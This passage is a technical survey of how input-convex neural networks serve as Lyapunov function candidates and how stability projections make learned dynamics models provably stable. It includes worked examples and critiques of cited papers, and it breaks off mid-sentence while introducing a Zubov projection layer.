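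Unrestricted ReLU networks need even less depth. In *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need*, Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues (2026) proved that two hidden layers can compute every continuous piecewise linear function exactly, convex or not. This settled how much depth is needed, which the main conjecture had held to grow like log₂ n. The reduction in depth comes with greater width. The explicit network for the maximum of N numbers in *Two Hidden Layers Suffice* (2026) has about N² units in its first hidden layer and up to 2^(O(N log N)) in its second.

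From here on, depth means the number of hidden layers, so the network above for three affine functions has depth 2. Bakaev and colleagues, who count the ReLUs on the longest path from input to output, also get 2, as do Park and Kim. Other papers include the linear output, so Brunck and colleagues call the same network depth 3, and Chen and colleagues and Gagneux and colleagues count three layers.

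The gap also appears with few inputs. For every k, Bakaev and colleagues construct a convex function of three variables that a ReLU network with two hidden layers can compute but no ICNN with k hidden layers can. An ICNN with about k² hidden layers can compute it.

These lower bounds concern exact equality on the whole space, and a shallower ICNN may still come close on a bounded region. But with two or more inputs, one hidden layer isn't enough even to approximate every convex function. Each unit bends the function along a complete straight line, and because the weights are non-negative, no other unit can cancel part of that bend. The function max(0, x₁, x₂) bends along three half-lines that meet at the origin, so a network with one hidden layer can't approximate it arbitrarily well. A candidate with two or more state variables should therefore have at least two hidden layers, unless a sum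 of functions that each vary along one direction is enough, as it is for a quadratic.

### Convex networks that are not ICNNs

With one hidden layer, the sign restriction excludes no convex functions. Gagneux and colleagues proved that if a one-hidden-layer ReLU network with a passthrough is convex, then an ICNN of the same width computes the same function. For example, 3·ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) has a negative output weight, but its slope is 1 to the left of zero and 3 to the right, so it is convex. Substituting ReLU(−x) = ReLU(x) − x gives

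3·ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = 2·ReLU(x) + x,

which is an ICNN with hidden-path weight 2 and passthrough weight 1. The general proof merges units that share a kink in the same way. The leftover linear term goes into the passthrough, and convexity forces every merged weight to be non-negative.

With two hidden layers this is no longer true. The network with a weight of −1 from the previous section computes a convex function with two hidden layers of two units, but Gagneux and colleagues proved that no ICNN of that size computes the same function. A deeper ICNN can, because the function is the maximum of six affine functions, for which five hidden layers of one unit are enough.

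One experiment tested how often a network is convex without meeting the ICNN sign condition, using 10,000 sets of random weights for each of several small networks with two inputs and two hidden layers. With two units per layer, about 1.6% of the networks met the condition, and about four times as many were convex. This ratio grew quickly with width. An ICNN of the same size may be able to compute some of the same functions as the convex networks that fail the condition. The experiment therefore measures how many convex weight settings the condition excludes, which can be more than the number of functions lost.

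They identified the convex networks with an exact test, which rests on how the slope changes when a single unit switches on. For each hidden unit, and each input at which that unit alone is switching, the test does the following:

1. Keep only the part of the network that comes after the unit, and set its biases to zero.
2. Fix every later unit as on or off, as it is at that input.
3. Feed in the number 1 and read the output.

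The output is the factor that multiplies the switching unit's slope in the network's slope. The network is convex exactly when this factor is never negative. The theorem assumes that each unit switches at some point where no other unit does, and that every bend comes from a single unit. Gagneux and colleagues expect a slightly modified version of this assumption to hold for almost all weights.

In the two-hidden-layer example, the test gives 0, 2 or 1 for the unit ReLU(x₁), depending on which second-layer units are on, so the unit passes despite its weight of −1.

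Finding all the switching patterns takes the most computation, because the number of flat pieces can grow exponentially with the number of units. The algorithm that Gagneux and colleagues build on lists the pieces on a bounded region of inputs within seconds, for networks with up to ten layers of hundreds of units. The test also works for convexity on a region alone, which would be enough for a local Lyapunov function. Someone could train an unrestricted network and check its convexity afterwards, but would have to start again if the network failed the test.

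### Gradients, rates and quasiconvex functions

The decrease condition involves ∇V, so a Lyapunov candidate must approximate the gradient as well as the values. For convex functions with a Lipschitz gradient, Park and Kim proved that the combined error of m affine pieces in d dimensions, averaged over the region, shrinks like m^(−1/d) in the worst case, and that no max-affine approximation does better. The error in the values alone shrinks like m^(−2/d).

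The gradient converges because the gap between a smooth convex function and its tangent bounds the difference between their slopes. For x² and its tangent at t, the gap is (x − t)² and the slope difference is 2|x − t|. The rate can't improve because a max-affine function with m pieces has only m different gradients, while the gradient of ½‖x‖² takes every value in a d-dimensional region. However the m gradients are placed, some values in that region are at least on the order of m^(−1/d) away from the nearest one.

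For an ICNN, this gives an upper bound of order ε^(−d) on the number of parameters needed for error ε. Halving the error multiplies the bound by 4 with two state variables and by 64 with six. The matching lower bound applies to max-affine functions with m pieces, but an ICNN can have far more pieces than parameters, as in the quadratic example above. The same rates hold for the smooth activations softplus and ELU.

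Park and Kim also treat quasiconvex functions, whose sublevel sets are all convex even if the function isn't. One example is 1 − e^(−x²), which flattens out far from zero. Their network takes the maximum of several terms, each a non-decreasing function of an ICNN's output. It needs on the order of ε^(−(d+1)) parameters, and the guarantee covers the function's values but not its gradient.

If a single term is enough, so that V = φ(g) with g convex and φ increasing, the convex rate and the gradient guarantee apply again. However, using V instead of g adds nothing for stability, because the chain rule gives ∇V·f = φ′(g)·∇g·f, so V decreases exactly when g does wherever φ′ is positive. A quasiconvex candidate can certify more than a convex one only if no increasing function makes it convex.

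### A candidate on a few state variables

If some convex V* meets the decrease condition with a margin, then any V whose gradient is close enough to that of V* also meets it. A stability proof therefore doesn't need a network that represents V* exactly. For Lyapunov candidates, the approximation results matter more than the depth bounds for exact representation.

For the linearised pendulum ẋ = Ax, the quadratic V* = 1.5θ² + θω + ω² decreases at the rate ‖x‖². If the gradient of a network V differs from ∇V* by at most δ at x, then V changes at a rate of at most −‖x‖² + 1.62·δ‖x‖, because ‖Ax‖ is at most about 1.62‖x‖. V therefore decreases if δ < 0.61‖x‖. This bound allows a gradient error of 0.61 at distance 1 from the equilibrium, but only 0.006 at distance 0.01.

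So no fixed error, however small, is enough arbitrarily close to the origin. Positivity can also fail there. The function h above approximates x² to within ¼, but it is zero on the whole interval from −½ to ½, so it isn't a Lyapunov candidate. More closely spaced tangents shrink this interval but never remove it. If a convex Lyapunov function exists, an ICNN can approximate it well enough on any bounded region that excludes a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium. Inside that neighbourhood, the approximation theorems aren't enough, and the candidate needs an addition such as a quadratic term.

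## How is the network turned into a Lyapunov candidate?

An ICNN g need not be zero at the equilibrium or positive elsewhere, as a Lyapunov candidate must be. Its weights decide where its lowest point lies, and it may not have one: g(x) = x is an ICNN and has no minimum. Manek and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models*, wrapped the network in a formula that gives a candidate for any weights:

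V(x) = σ(g(x) − g(0)) + ε‖x‖².

Here σ is a convex, non-decreasing, non-negative function with σ(0) = 0, and ε is a small positive constant. Manek and Kolter also considered moving the network's minimum to the origin, but training would then have to find that minimum repeatedly, which takes a lot of computation. They also rejected a network without biases because it can represent far fewer functions.

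### Shift, clip and add a quadratic

Let σ = ReLU for now, ε = 0.01, and g(x) = |x − 1|, which an ICNN computes as 2·ReLU(x − 1) − x + 1.

| x | g(x) | g(x) − g(0) | after clipping | V(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.01 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.09 |

The shift makes the function zero at the origin, but g has its minimum at x = 1, so the shifted function is −1 there. Clipping with σ sets the negative values to zero, which makes the function zero on the whole interval from 0 to 2. On that interval, V varies only through the quadratic term. This term guarantees V(x) ≥ ε‖x‖² everywhere, so V is positive away from the origin and grows without bound as ‖x‖ increases.

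V is still convex. Subtracting a constant doesn't affect convexity, σ meets the composition rule, and the sum rule covers the quadratic term.

Taking the absolute value, as *Lyapunov-Net* (2021) does for any network, would also remove the negative values, but it can create the extra local minima that convexity rules out. In the example, the absolute value of the shifted function would rise to 1 at x = 1 and fall back to 0 at x = 2, giving V a second local minimum there.

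The clip and the quadratic term ensure positivity for any g, convex or not. *Data-Driven Control with Inherent Lyapunov Stability* (2023) uses the same formula with an unrestricted network, on the grounds that an ICNN limits what V can represent. Without the ICNN, V is no longer guaranteed to have a single stationary point.

### What a nearly flat region does to a certificate

Unless g has its minimum at the origin, there is a region where g(x) < g(0) and V is just ε‖x‖². The gradient there is 2εx, so the decrease condition becomes x·f(x) < 0, which means the state must move closer to the origin in Euclidean distance. The trained network has no effect on the condition in this region.

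Many stable systems fail this test. For the damped pendulum, x·f(x) = θω − ω sin θ − ω². At θ = 1, ω = 0.1 this is about 0.006, so the distance from the origin grows. If the flat region contains that state, V rises there. A larger ε doesn't help, because it scales V's rate of change there without changing its sign. In discrete time, V(f(x)) is at least ε‖f(x)‖², so V can decrease from a state in the flat region only if the next state is closer to the origin.

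Flat regions also distort the sublevel sets. Suppose the decrease condition in the example is proved for all x between −2 and 2. The largest sublevel set that fits in this interval has c = 0.04 and runs from about −0.04 to 2, so the certificate covers almost none of the negative starting states.

Numerical errors are also a problem because V and its rate of change are both tiny near any equilibrium. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) warns that these errors can give the wrong sign, so it checks the neighbourhood of the origin separately from the rest. A flat region causes the same problem over a larger part of the state space.

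Training can discourage flatness. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) trains candidates for discrete-time systems with the penalty ReLU(V(f(x)) − V(x) + δ), where f includes the controller. For positive δ, the penalty vanishes only if V falls by at least δ in one step. In a flat region V can't fall by more than ε‖x‖², so the penalty stays positive there if δ is larger than that. To avoid flat functions, the paper also uses a term that pushes V above a multiple of min(‖x‖, κ), where κ is a constant. It drops this term for ICNNs because those candidates are already positive. The term could still be worth keeping, since a candidate can be positive everywhere but too flat to be of much use.

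### The smoothed ReLU

The continuous-time decrease condition uses ∇V, which ReLU's kink can leave undefined. Manek and Kolter replace ReLU, both inside g and as the outer σ, with the smoothed ReLU

- σ(t) = 0 for t ≤ 0,
- σ(t) = t²/(2d) for 0 < t < d,
- σ(t) = t − d/2 for t ≥ d,

where d > 0 is the width of the rounded part. The pieces fit together: at t = d both formulas give the value d/2 and the slope 1. The slope rises from 0 to 1 and never falls, so σ is convex and non-decreasing.

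Softplus is also smooth, but it fails as the outer σ because softplus(0) = log 2, which would make V(0) ≈ 0.69. Subtracting log 2 makes V(0) = 0 but can make V negative elsewhere. In the example, V(1) would be log(1 + e^(−1)) − log 2 + 0.01 ≈ −0.37. Softplus can still be used inside g, since the shift removes whatever value g has at the origin. Kashima, Yoshiuchi and Kawano (2022), in *Learning Stabilizable Deep Dynamics Models*, point out that other continuously differentiable activations work for asymptotic rather than exponential stability, provided the outer one is never negative and is zero at zero.

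### A single stationary point

Convexity already rules out a second stationary point, because ∇V(x)·x ≥ V(x) for every differentiable convex candidate. The quadratic term adds a lower bound on the size of the gradient:

∇V(x)·x ≥ V(x) ≥ ε‖x‖².

The left side is at most ‖∇V(x)‖·‖x‖, so dividing by ‖x‖ gives ‖∇V(x)‖ ≥ ε‖x‖ for any weights. Manek and Kolter need this bound because they correct a learned model of the dynamics with a formula that divides by ‖∇V‖².

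We can double the bound by treating the two parts of V separately. The clipped network C(x) = σ(g(x) − g(0)) is convex and zero at the origin, so ∇C(x)·x ≥ C(x) ≥ 0. The quadratic term adds 2ε‖x‖² to ∇V(x)·x. By Cauchy–Schwarz, ‖∇V(x)‖ ≥ 2ε‖x‖, with equality where C is flat.

### An upper bound, near and far

Exponential stability also needs V to lie below a multiple of ‖x‖². Let L be a Lipschitz constant of g, so that |g(x) − g(0)| ≤ L‖x‖. The smoothed ReLU satisfies σ(t) ≤ t²/(2d) for every t, because for t ≥ d the difference between the two sides is (t − d)²/(2d). Therefore

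ε‖x‖² ≤ V(x) ≤ M‖x‖², with M = L²/(2d) + ε.

This holds at every x, but V behaves differently near the origin and far from it. The clipped network grows at most linearly, bounded by L‖x‖, so the quadratic term dominates once ‖x‖ exceeds L/ε. Manek and Kolter describe V as linear for large x, which is true only of the network part. Their upper bound on the gradient also involves only the weights and omits the quadratic term's contribution. Kashima and colleagues include it in their bound, ‖∇V(x)‖ ≤ 2ε‖x‖ + L, where L is the sum over layers i of the norm of W_i times the norms of all later U_j.

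If V̇ ≤ −αV, then ‖x(t)‖ ≤ √(M/ε)·‖x(0)‖·e^(−αt/2), so the bound loosens as M/ε grows. With L = 1, d = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, M is 5.01 and √(M/ε) is about 22, so under this bound a state could move to about 22 times its starting distance from the origin before it returns. Every network has such a bound, but M depends on the weights, so no single M works for all networks.

With a plain ReLU as the outer σ, V may have no quadratic upper bound. In the example, V(−0.01) is about 0.01, which is 100 times x², and the ratio grows without limit as x approaches zero from the left. This is why Ledesma Martin and Pauli, who clip with ReLU, claim only a lower bound for their ICNN candidates.

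### A restriction close to the equilibrium

Near the origin, the smoothed clip σ leaves V equal to ε‖x‖² to leading order in at least half of all directions. If ∇g(0) is not zero, g drops below g(0) in half of all directions, and σ returns zero there close to the origin. If ∇g(0) is zero, g(x) − g(0) grows only like ‖x‖², and the quadratic piece of σ squares this, giving a term of order ‖x‖⁴.

Suppose f(x) ≈ Ax near the origin. In those directions V changes at a rate of about 2ε·xᵀAx. Since xᵀAx is the same for x and −x, its sign in half of the directions determines its sign in all of them, so V can decrease all the way to the origin only if xᵀAx ≤ 0 for every x.

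The stable system ẋ₁ = −x₁ + 4x₂, ẋ₂ = −x₂ has the convex Lyapunov function x₁² + 5x₂², which changes at the rate −2(x₁ − 2x₂)² − 2x₂². But xᵀAx = 2 at x = (1, 1), where A is the system matrix, so no setting of the weights makes the smoothed candidate a certificate for this system. The obstacle is the candidate's formula, in particular the term ε‖x‖².

One remedy is to replace ε‖x‖² with xᵀPx, where P solves the Lyapunov equation for A. V remains positive and convex, and it now decreases in the flat directions.

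Liu (2026), in *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks*, gives up convexity and uses the candidate V_p(x)·exp(N(x) − N(0)). Here N is an ordinary tanh network and V_p is a fixed Lyapunov function for the dominant part of the dynamics near the origin, such as xᵀPx. The exponential is positive, so the candidate is positive away from the origin for any weights. The exponential also tends to 1 at the origin, and Liu uses this to prove that, whatever the weights, the candidate decreases along trajectories in some neighbourhood of the origin. Outside that neighbourhood, extra stationary points can't be ruled out until the decrease condition is verified.

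### Subtracting the tangent plane instead

Roth, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, avoid clipping. They subtract the network's tangent plane at the equilibrium:

V(x) = g(x) − g(0) − ∇g(0)·x + ε‖x‖².

By the first-order inequality, g lies on or above its tangent plane, so the sum of the first three terms is never negative. The sum is also convex, because subtracting an affine function preserves convexity. Without an outer σ, the objection to softplus no longer applies.

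A single softplus unit in one dimension, g(x) = log(1 + e^x), shows the difference. It has no minimum, since it keeps falling to the left. After the shift it is negative for all x < 0, so clipping leaves nothing there but the ε term. Subtracting the tangent line, whose slope is ½, gives

log(1 + e^x) − log 2 − x/2 = log cosh(x/2),

which is symmetric, positive away from zero and close to x²/8 near it. So the whole network helps to shape V near the origin. The matrix of second derivatives there is that of g plus 2ε times the identity, and an ICNN can give it the proportions of x₁² + 5x₂², which the clipped candidate could not reach.

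This version needs a smooth network. A ReLU network is linear around almost every point, so near the origin it usually equals its tangent plane, and the difference is zero there. For g(x) = |x − 1|, the tangent line at 0 is 1 − x, and the difference is zero for all x ≤ 1, a longer flat stretch than clipping produced. Training also takes slightly more computation, because ∇g(0) changes with every weight update.

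Roth and colleagues say one can leave out the ε term in practice, because the network tends to be strictly convex near the equilibrium anyway. One must then check after training that the matrix of second derivatives at the equilibrium is positive definite. They prove that this condition is enough, because it makes the equilibrium a strict local minimum, and convexity along rays then makes V positive at every other state. Growth and the single stationary point follow as for any convex candidate.

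Their formula works for any equilibrium x₀ if x − x₀ replaces x, and training can find x₀ from data. They tested this on measurements from two connected water tanks, which drain to a level of zero when the pump is off. Twenty models that started from random guesses placed the equilibrium between −0.196 and 0.432 volts on the level sensor, which reads 10 volts when the tank overflows. These models predicted about as well as models with the equilibrium fixed at zero.

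In optimisation, the quantity g(x) − g(y) − ∇g(y)·(x − y) is called the Bregman distance. *Structured Neural-PI Control with End-to-End Stability and Output Tracking Guarantees* (2023) uses it to build a Lyapunov function for a controller whose equilibrium need not be known in advance, because the proof works for whichever equilibrium the system has.

### The 1-norm in place of the squared norm

*Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) adds the 1-norm |R(x − x*)|₁, the sum of the absolute values of the entries of R(x − x*), to the network's output. Here x* is the equilibrium and R is a full-rank matrix. The network is piecewise linear, unrestricted and unclipped, so its output may fall linearly as the state leaves x*. Near x*, a quadratic term is too small to outweigh this fall, but the 1-norm can outweigh it if R is large enough. This is guaranteed only near x*, because the network's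 output may fall faster further out.

With an ICNN and a clip, positivity already holds globally, and the reason to prefer the 1-norm to the squared norm is that it makes verification easier. Ledesma Martin and Pauli verify the decrease condition by maximising V(f(x)) − V(x) over small boxes of states. If V consists of ReLUs and ε‖x‖₁, it is piecewise linear, and the problem is a mixed-integer linear program. The squared norm makes the objective quadratic and in general non-convex, so the problem is harder to solve. On an inverted pendulum, joint training and verification took 93 seconds with the 1-norm and 187 with the squared norm, averaged over the successful runs. All five runs succeeded with the 1-norm and four of five with the squared norm. On a path-following task the times were 56 and 102 seconds, and every run succeeded. The spread between runs was about as large as these gaps, so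 five runs per variant are weak evidence for the size of the speed-up.

The 1-norm also shrinks more slowly than the squared norm near the origin. At a distance of 0.01 the term is at least 0.01ε, whereas the squared norm would give 0.0001ε. However, the 1-norm has a kink wherever a state variable is zero. This does not matter in discrete time, because the decrease condition uses no gradient, but a continuous-time proof would need generalised gradients.

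### Removing the biases

If every bias is zero and every activation is zero at zero, g(0) = 0 without a shift. If the last activation is also never negative, the origin is a minimum. Khader, Yin and colleagues built the potential energy of a robot controller this way, with smoothed ReLUs, in *Learning Deep Energy Shaping Policies for Stability-Guaranteed Manipulation* (2021). The minimum may not be unique, so they added a quadratic term with learned coefficients kept between 0.001 and 5.

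Removing the biases restricts the functions the network can represent, most clearly with plain ReLUs. Doubling the input then doubles the output of every layer, so g(tx) = t·g(x) for all t ≥ 0. The graph of g is a cone, and all its sublevel sets are scaled copies of one shape. With one input, g can only be V-shaped, with two adjustable slopes. Smoothed ReLUs round the tip, but g is still close to a cone where the unit inputs are large compared with d. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (2023) also criticises the loss of parameters in unrestricted networks. It instead keeps the biases, subtracts the value at the origin, and uses a training penalty to push V above zero elsewhere, so positivity must be checked afterwards. Khader and colleagues note that an ICNN could keep its biases if its minimum were found by convex optimisation, a step that Manek and Kolter wanted to avoid.

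### The conditions that hold for every setting of the weights

With smoothed ReLUs, non-negative hidden-path weights and ε > 0, the shifted and clipped candidate has these properties before any training:

- V(0) = 0.
- V(x) ≥ ε‖x‖², so V is positive at every other state.
- V grows without bound, and the sublevel set at c lies within distance √(c/ε) of the origin.
- V is convex and continuously differentiable, and its gradient vanishes only at the origin.
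- V(x) ≤ M‖x‖² for some M that depends on the weights.

The list does not include the decrease condition. Like every smooth convex candidate, V decreases along ẋ = −x and increases along ẋ = x, whatever the weights. For almost any system of interest, whether V decreases depends on the weights.

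## How does a convex candidate make a learned model of dynamics stable?

When we learn the dynamics f from data, we can choose V and change f so that V decreases along it, instead of searching for a V that decreases along a fixed f. In Manek and Kolter's method, a network f̂, the nominal model, outputs a velocity at each state, and a formula corrects every velocity that would make V fall too slowly. The corrected model is stable whatever the weights of f̂ and V.

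### The stability projection

For a state x and a rate α > 0, the velocities f that satisfy ∇V(x)·f ≤ −αV(x) form a half-space, meaning all points on one side of a plane perpendicular to ∇V(x). The stability projection returns the point of this half-space nearest to f̂(x).

If f̂(x) already lies in the half-space, nothing changes. If not, the shortest route to the plane runs perpendicular to it, so f = f̂ − t∇V for some t > 0. The plane is reached when ∇V·f̂ − t‖∇V‖² = −αV, which gives t = (∇V·f̂ + αV)/‖∇V‖². One formula covers both cases:

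f(x) = f̂(x) − ∇V(x) · ReLU(∇V(x)·f̂(x) + αV(x)) / ‖∇V(x)‖².

For V = ‖x‖², x = (1, 0), f̂(x) = (1, 1) and α = 1, the gradient ∇V is (2, 0). The nominal velocity f̂ would make V grow at rate 2, when it should fall at a rate of at least 1. The ReLU term is 2 + 1 = 3 and ‖∇V‖² is 4, so the correction is (2, 0)·¾ = (1.5, 0). Subtracting it from f̂ gives f = (−0.5, 1), and ∇V·f = −1, as required. The second component of the velocity, along the level set of V, is unchanged.

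*HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) applies the same formula to any single linear inequality that a network's output must satisfy, not only the stability condition, and extends it to several inequalities at once.

A convex candidate V has no stationary points away from the origin, which matters because no velocity could meet the condition at such a point. Convexity also limits the size of the correction. The inequality ∇V·x ≥ V gives V/‖∇V‖ ≤ ‖x‖, so the correction is never longer than ‖f̂(x)‖ + α‖x‖. Dividing by ‖∇V‖² therefore can't make the model blow up where V is nearly flat.

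Training compares the corrected velocity f(x), not f̂(x), with the measured one and adjusts the weights of both networks by gradient descent, so the data can reshape V as well as f̂. This problem is not convex, and Manek and Kolter point out that this is true even for a linear system ẋ = Ax with V = xᵀPx, because the stability condition is convex in A and in P separately but not jointly.

The modeller chooses the rate α beforehand, and if it is too large, the model cannot represent systems that converge slowly. For example, the linearised pendulum approaches rest like e^(−0.5t), but the corrected model must converge at least as fast as e^(−αt/2), so no model with α > 1 can match the pendulum exactly.

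### Why the model converges

Along a trajectory of the corrected model, V̇ ≤ −αV. The derivative of e^(αt)·V(x(t)) is e^(αt)(V̇ + αV), which is never positive, so V(x(t)) ≤ e^(−αt)·V(x(0)). The candidate of the previous section lies between ε‖x‖² and M‖x‖², and therefore

ε‖x(t)‖² ≤ V(x(t)) ≤ e^(−αt)·V(x(0)) ≤ e^(−αt)·M‖x(0)‖².

Dividing by ε and taking square roots gives the bound stated in the previous section:

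‖x(t)‖ ≤ √(M/ε) · ‖x(0)‖ · e^(−αt/2).

Manek and Kolter use M/ε instead of √(M/ε). Their bound also holds, since M is at least ε, but it is much looser. In the earlier example, the constant becomes 501 instead of about 22.

The argument assumes nothing about f̂ except that trajectories exist. It holds from every starting state, including states far from any training data, where an ordinary network's behaviour is unpredictable.

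### Three experiments

Manek and Kolter's first experiment used untrained networks. They drew random weights for a nominal model with two hidden layers of 100 units and for an ICNN of the same size, both on a two-dimensional state. The nominal velocities had no particular pattern, but trajectories that followed the corrected velocities all led to the origin. This illustrates the theorem but doesn't test whether the model can learn.

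The second experiment used damped pendulums with n rigid links, whose state has 2n entries. The nominal model again had two hidden layers of 100 units, and the ICNN had two of 60. The training data were pairs of states and velocities from a simulator. With one link, the model tracked the simulated motion accurately over long periods. With eight links, the errors of the stable model and a plain network both grew at first, but over 999 time steps the stable model's error then shrank while the plain network's kept growing.

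The late improvement is partly built in, because a damped pendulum comes to rest and so does every model of this kind. The two must therefore eventually agree if they settle at the same place. The plain network had to learn from data that the motion dies out, whereas the stable model's construction guarantees it. This is an advantage when the prior knowledge is correct.

The third experiment generated video textures, short clips of moving scenes that continue indefinitely. A variational autoencoder compressed each frame to a vector of 320 numbers and reconstructed frames from such vectors. The dynamics model used this vector as its state and learned to predict the next frame's vector. Starting from one frame, an unconstrained model soon diverged and produced a static image, while the stable model kept producing realistic frames. Manek and Kolter judged this by eye and gave no error figures.

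The theorem applies less well to this experiment than to the pendulums. The training loss uses f(z) as the next state, but the projection enforces the continuous-time condition, which doesn't guarantee that a discrete update is stable. With V = x², the function f(x) = −2x satisfies 2x·f(x) ≤ −αx² for every α up to 4, yet each application doubles the distance from the origin. If the model does converge as in the theorem, the video must eventually freeze, because the state approaches a single point.

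### Discrete time: shrinking the next state

For a step rule, Lawrence, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Almost Surely Stable Deep Dynamics*, require V(f(x)) ≤ βV(x) for a fixed β between 0 and 1. The allowed next states form a sublevel set of V, and in general no formula gives the point of that set nearest to f̂(x). They therefore pull the proposed state straight towards the origin:

f(x) = γ·f̂(x), with γ = min(1, βV(x)/V(f̂(x))).

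The proof uses convexity in one line. Write y = f̂(x). Since γ lies between 0 and 1 and V(0) = 0,

V(γy) = V(γy + (1 − γ)·0) ≤ γV(y) + (1 − γ)V(0) = γV(y) ≤ βV(x).

The first inequality can fail if V isn't convex. For example, if V(y) = √|y|, shrinking y to a quarter of its length only halves V.

The scaling usually shrinks the prediction more than necessary. Let β = 0.9, V(x) = 1 and V(f̂(x)) = 4, so that V must fall to at most 0.9. The formula gives γ = 0.9/4 = 0.225. If V is quadratic, V(γy) = γ²V(y), so this γ lowers V to about 0.20, whereas γ = √0.225 ≈ 0.474 would have been enough. The formula is exact only when V grows linearly along the ray from the origin through f̂(x). A clipped ICNN comes close to this wherever its network part outweighs the term ε‖x‖².

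The second method of Lawrence and colleagues avoids this waste and does not require V to be convex. It solves V(γ·f̂(x)) = βV(x) for γ numerically. A solution between 0 and 1 exists because the left side is smaller than the right at γ = 0 and larger at γ = 1. The solver takes Newton steps and switches to bisection whenever a step leaves the interval. The method assumes that V increases along every ray from the origin, which is true of every differentiable convex candidate and of many others. The model is trained by differentiating the equation at its solution, without recording the solver's steps. Lawrence and colleagues prove that the resulting model is globally exponentially stable and locally Lipschitz.

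The models with a solver ran 1.5 to 3 times slower, while the closed formula added almost no running time. A solver also stops at a tolerance, and stability is guaranteed only where that tolerance is at most (1 − β)V(x). With the paper's β of 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.001 on V, the guarantee covers states where V is at least 0.1, but not those closest to the equilibrium.

Lawrence and colleagues compared the methods on a two-dimensional system resembling a pendulum with a saturating controller, using training trajectories of 40 steps from a 14 × 14 grid of starting states. Two models used convex candidates and the closed formula, and both strayed from the true path. The third used a non-convex candidate and the solver, and followed the path more closely. Because the third model differed from the others in both respects, its better fit could come from the non-convex V, the solver's gentler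 scaling, or both.

The method also applies to random dynamics, where the network outputs a mixture of Gaussian distributions for the next state. The scaling acts on the mean μ of the mixture, so that V(μ) falls from step to step. The state can still stray far from the origin if the noise stays large, so the method also bounds the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix by a constant times V(μ). The expected squared distance from the origin is the trace of the covariance plus ‖μ‖², and both terms are then at most a constant times V(μ). The expected squared distance therefore stays as small as desired if the system starts close enough to the origin.

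This requires noise that shrinks to zero at the equilibrium, so it excludes systems where sensors or wind add the same amount of noise everywhere. The test system met this requirement. The stable model, trained on runs of only 10 steps, predicted 20 new trajectories better than an unconstrained mixture network did.

### At the equilibrium itself

The projection formula divides by ‖∇V‖², which is zero at the origin, so f(0) = 0 has to be set by hand. Whether f is continuous there depends on f̂. If f̂(0) = 0, the bound on the correction gives

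‖f(x)‖ ≤ 2‖f̂(x)‖ + α‖x‖,

and the right side goes to zero with x. Pauli and Barreau (2026), in *Joint Learning of Control Lyapunov Functions and Controllers via Stable-by-Design Surrogates*, give the same short argument for a variant in which a learned function sets the rate of decrease.

If f̂(0) is not zero, the corrected dynamics f are discontinuous at the origin. For example, let f̂ = (1, 0) everywhere, V = ‖x‖² and α = 1. The corrected velocity is (−r/2, 0) at x = (r, 0) and (1, −r/2) at x = (0, r). As r shrinks, these tend to (0, 0) and (1, 0), so no choice of f(0) makes f continuous. An ordinary network almost never outputs exactly zero at the origin, and the theorem of Manek and Kolter doesn't require it to. Kashima and colleagues assume f̂(0) = 0. Subtracting the network's value at the origin from its output enforces this.

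Continuity of f guarantees that a trajectory exists from each starting state, and Lipschitz continuity also guarantees that there is only one. But f can fail to be Lipschitz continuous even when f̂(0) = 0. For example, let V = x₁² + x₂⁴ and f̂ = (x₂, 0). The first component of f is s at (0, s) but less than s/2 at (2s³, s), where the gradient of V has turned by 45 degrees. The velocity changes by more than s/2 over a distance of 2s³, so the slope exceeds 1/(4s²), which is 2,500 at s = 0.01 and grows without limit as s approaches 0.

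This example goes wrong because ∇V vanishes faster than f̂ in one direction. In *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction*, Harting, Johansson and colleagues (2026) show that a projection of this type is locally Lipschitz if ‖f̂‖/‖∇V‖ and a similar ratio for the prescribed decrease stay bounded near the origin. They also write that such projections are not locally Lipschitz at an equilibrium, because ∇V/‖∇V‖² diverges there. That claim seems too strong for the clipped ICNN candidate. Its gradient has norm at least 2ε‖x‖, so both ratios are bounded if f̂ is Lipschitz and f̂(0) = 0. The resulting Lipschitz constant can still be of order 1/ε, so with a small ε the velocities may turn very sharply near the equilibrium.

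Stability is harder to enforce in systems with delays, where the velocity depends on past states. Schlaginhaufen, Wenk and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models for Partially Observed or Delayed Dynamical Systems*, use the same ICNN candidate for these systems. Their stability condition requires V to decrease only when it is close to or above its recent values. A projection enforcing this condition would switch on and off along a trajectory, causing jumps that solvers for delay equations handle poorly. They add the condition to the training loss instead. The trained model also runs faster because it doesn't have to evaluate V, but its stability is no longer guaranteed for every setting of the weights.

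### Systems that are stable only nearby

The projection makes every state converge to the origin, but many real systems don't behave that way. In the earlier example ẋ = −x + x³, states beyond ±1 diverge to infinity, and the true velocity at x = 2 is 6. Any candidate without extra stationary points increases to the right of the origin, so the corrected velocity at x = 2 must be negative. The model's error there is therefore more than 6, whatever V, α and f̂ are.

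The pendulum in Manek and Kolter's experiment has a milder form of the same problem. A real pendulum balanced upright at θ = π stays still, but the model must move there at a speed of at least αV/‖∇V‖. This minimum is only about 0.015 for α = 0.01 and the quadratic V found earlier for the linearised pendulum. The disagreement is greater past the upright position, because a real pendulum comes to rest at θ = 2π and the model must return to θ = 0.

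Harting and colleagues explain why tuning doesn't remove the error. The boundary of a region of attraction consists of trajectories, so if it is a level set of V, the true velocity there has no component along ∇V. Even a perfect nominal model then receives a correction of length αV/‖∇V‖. Making this correction small would require a very large ∇V at the boundary.

Their remedy builds the boundary into the model. It rests on an equation due to the Russian mathematician Vladimir Zubov, which in the version they use reads

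∇V(x)·f(x) = −(1 − V(x)²)·φ(x),

where φ is positive away from the origin and V tends to 1 at the edge of the region. If V solves this equation, the region of attraction is exactly the set where V < 1. With n = ∇V/‖∇V‖, their *Zubov projection layer* removes the component of f̂ along n and puts a prescribed one in its place:

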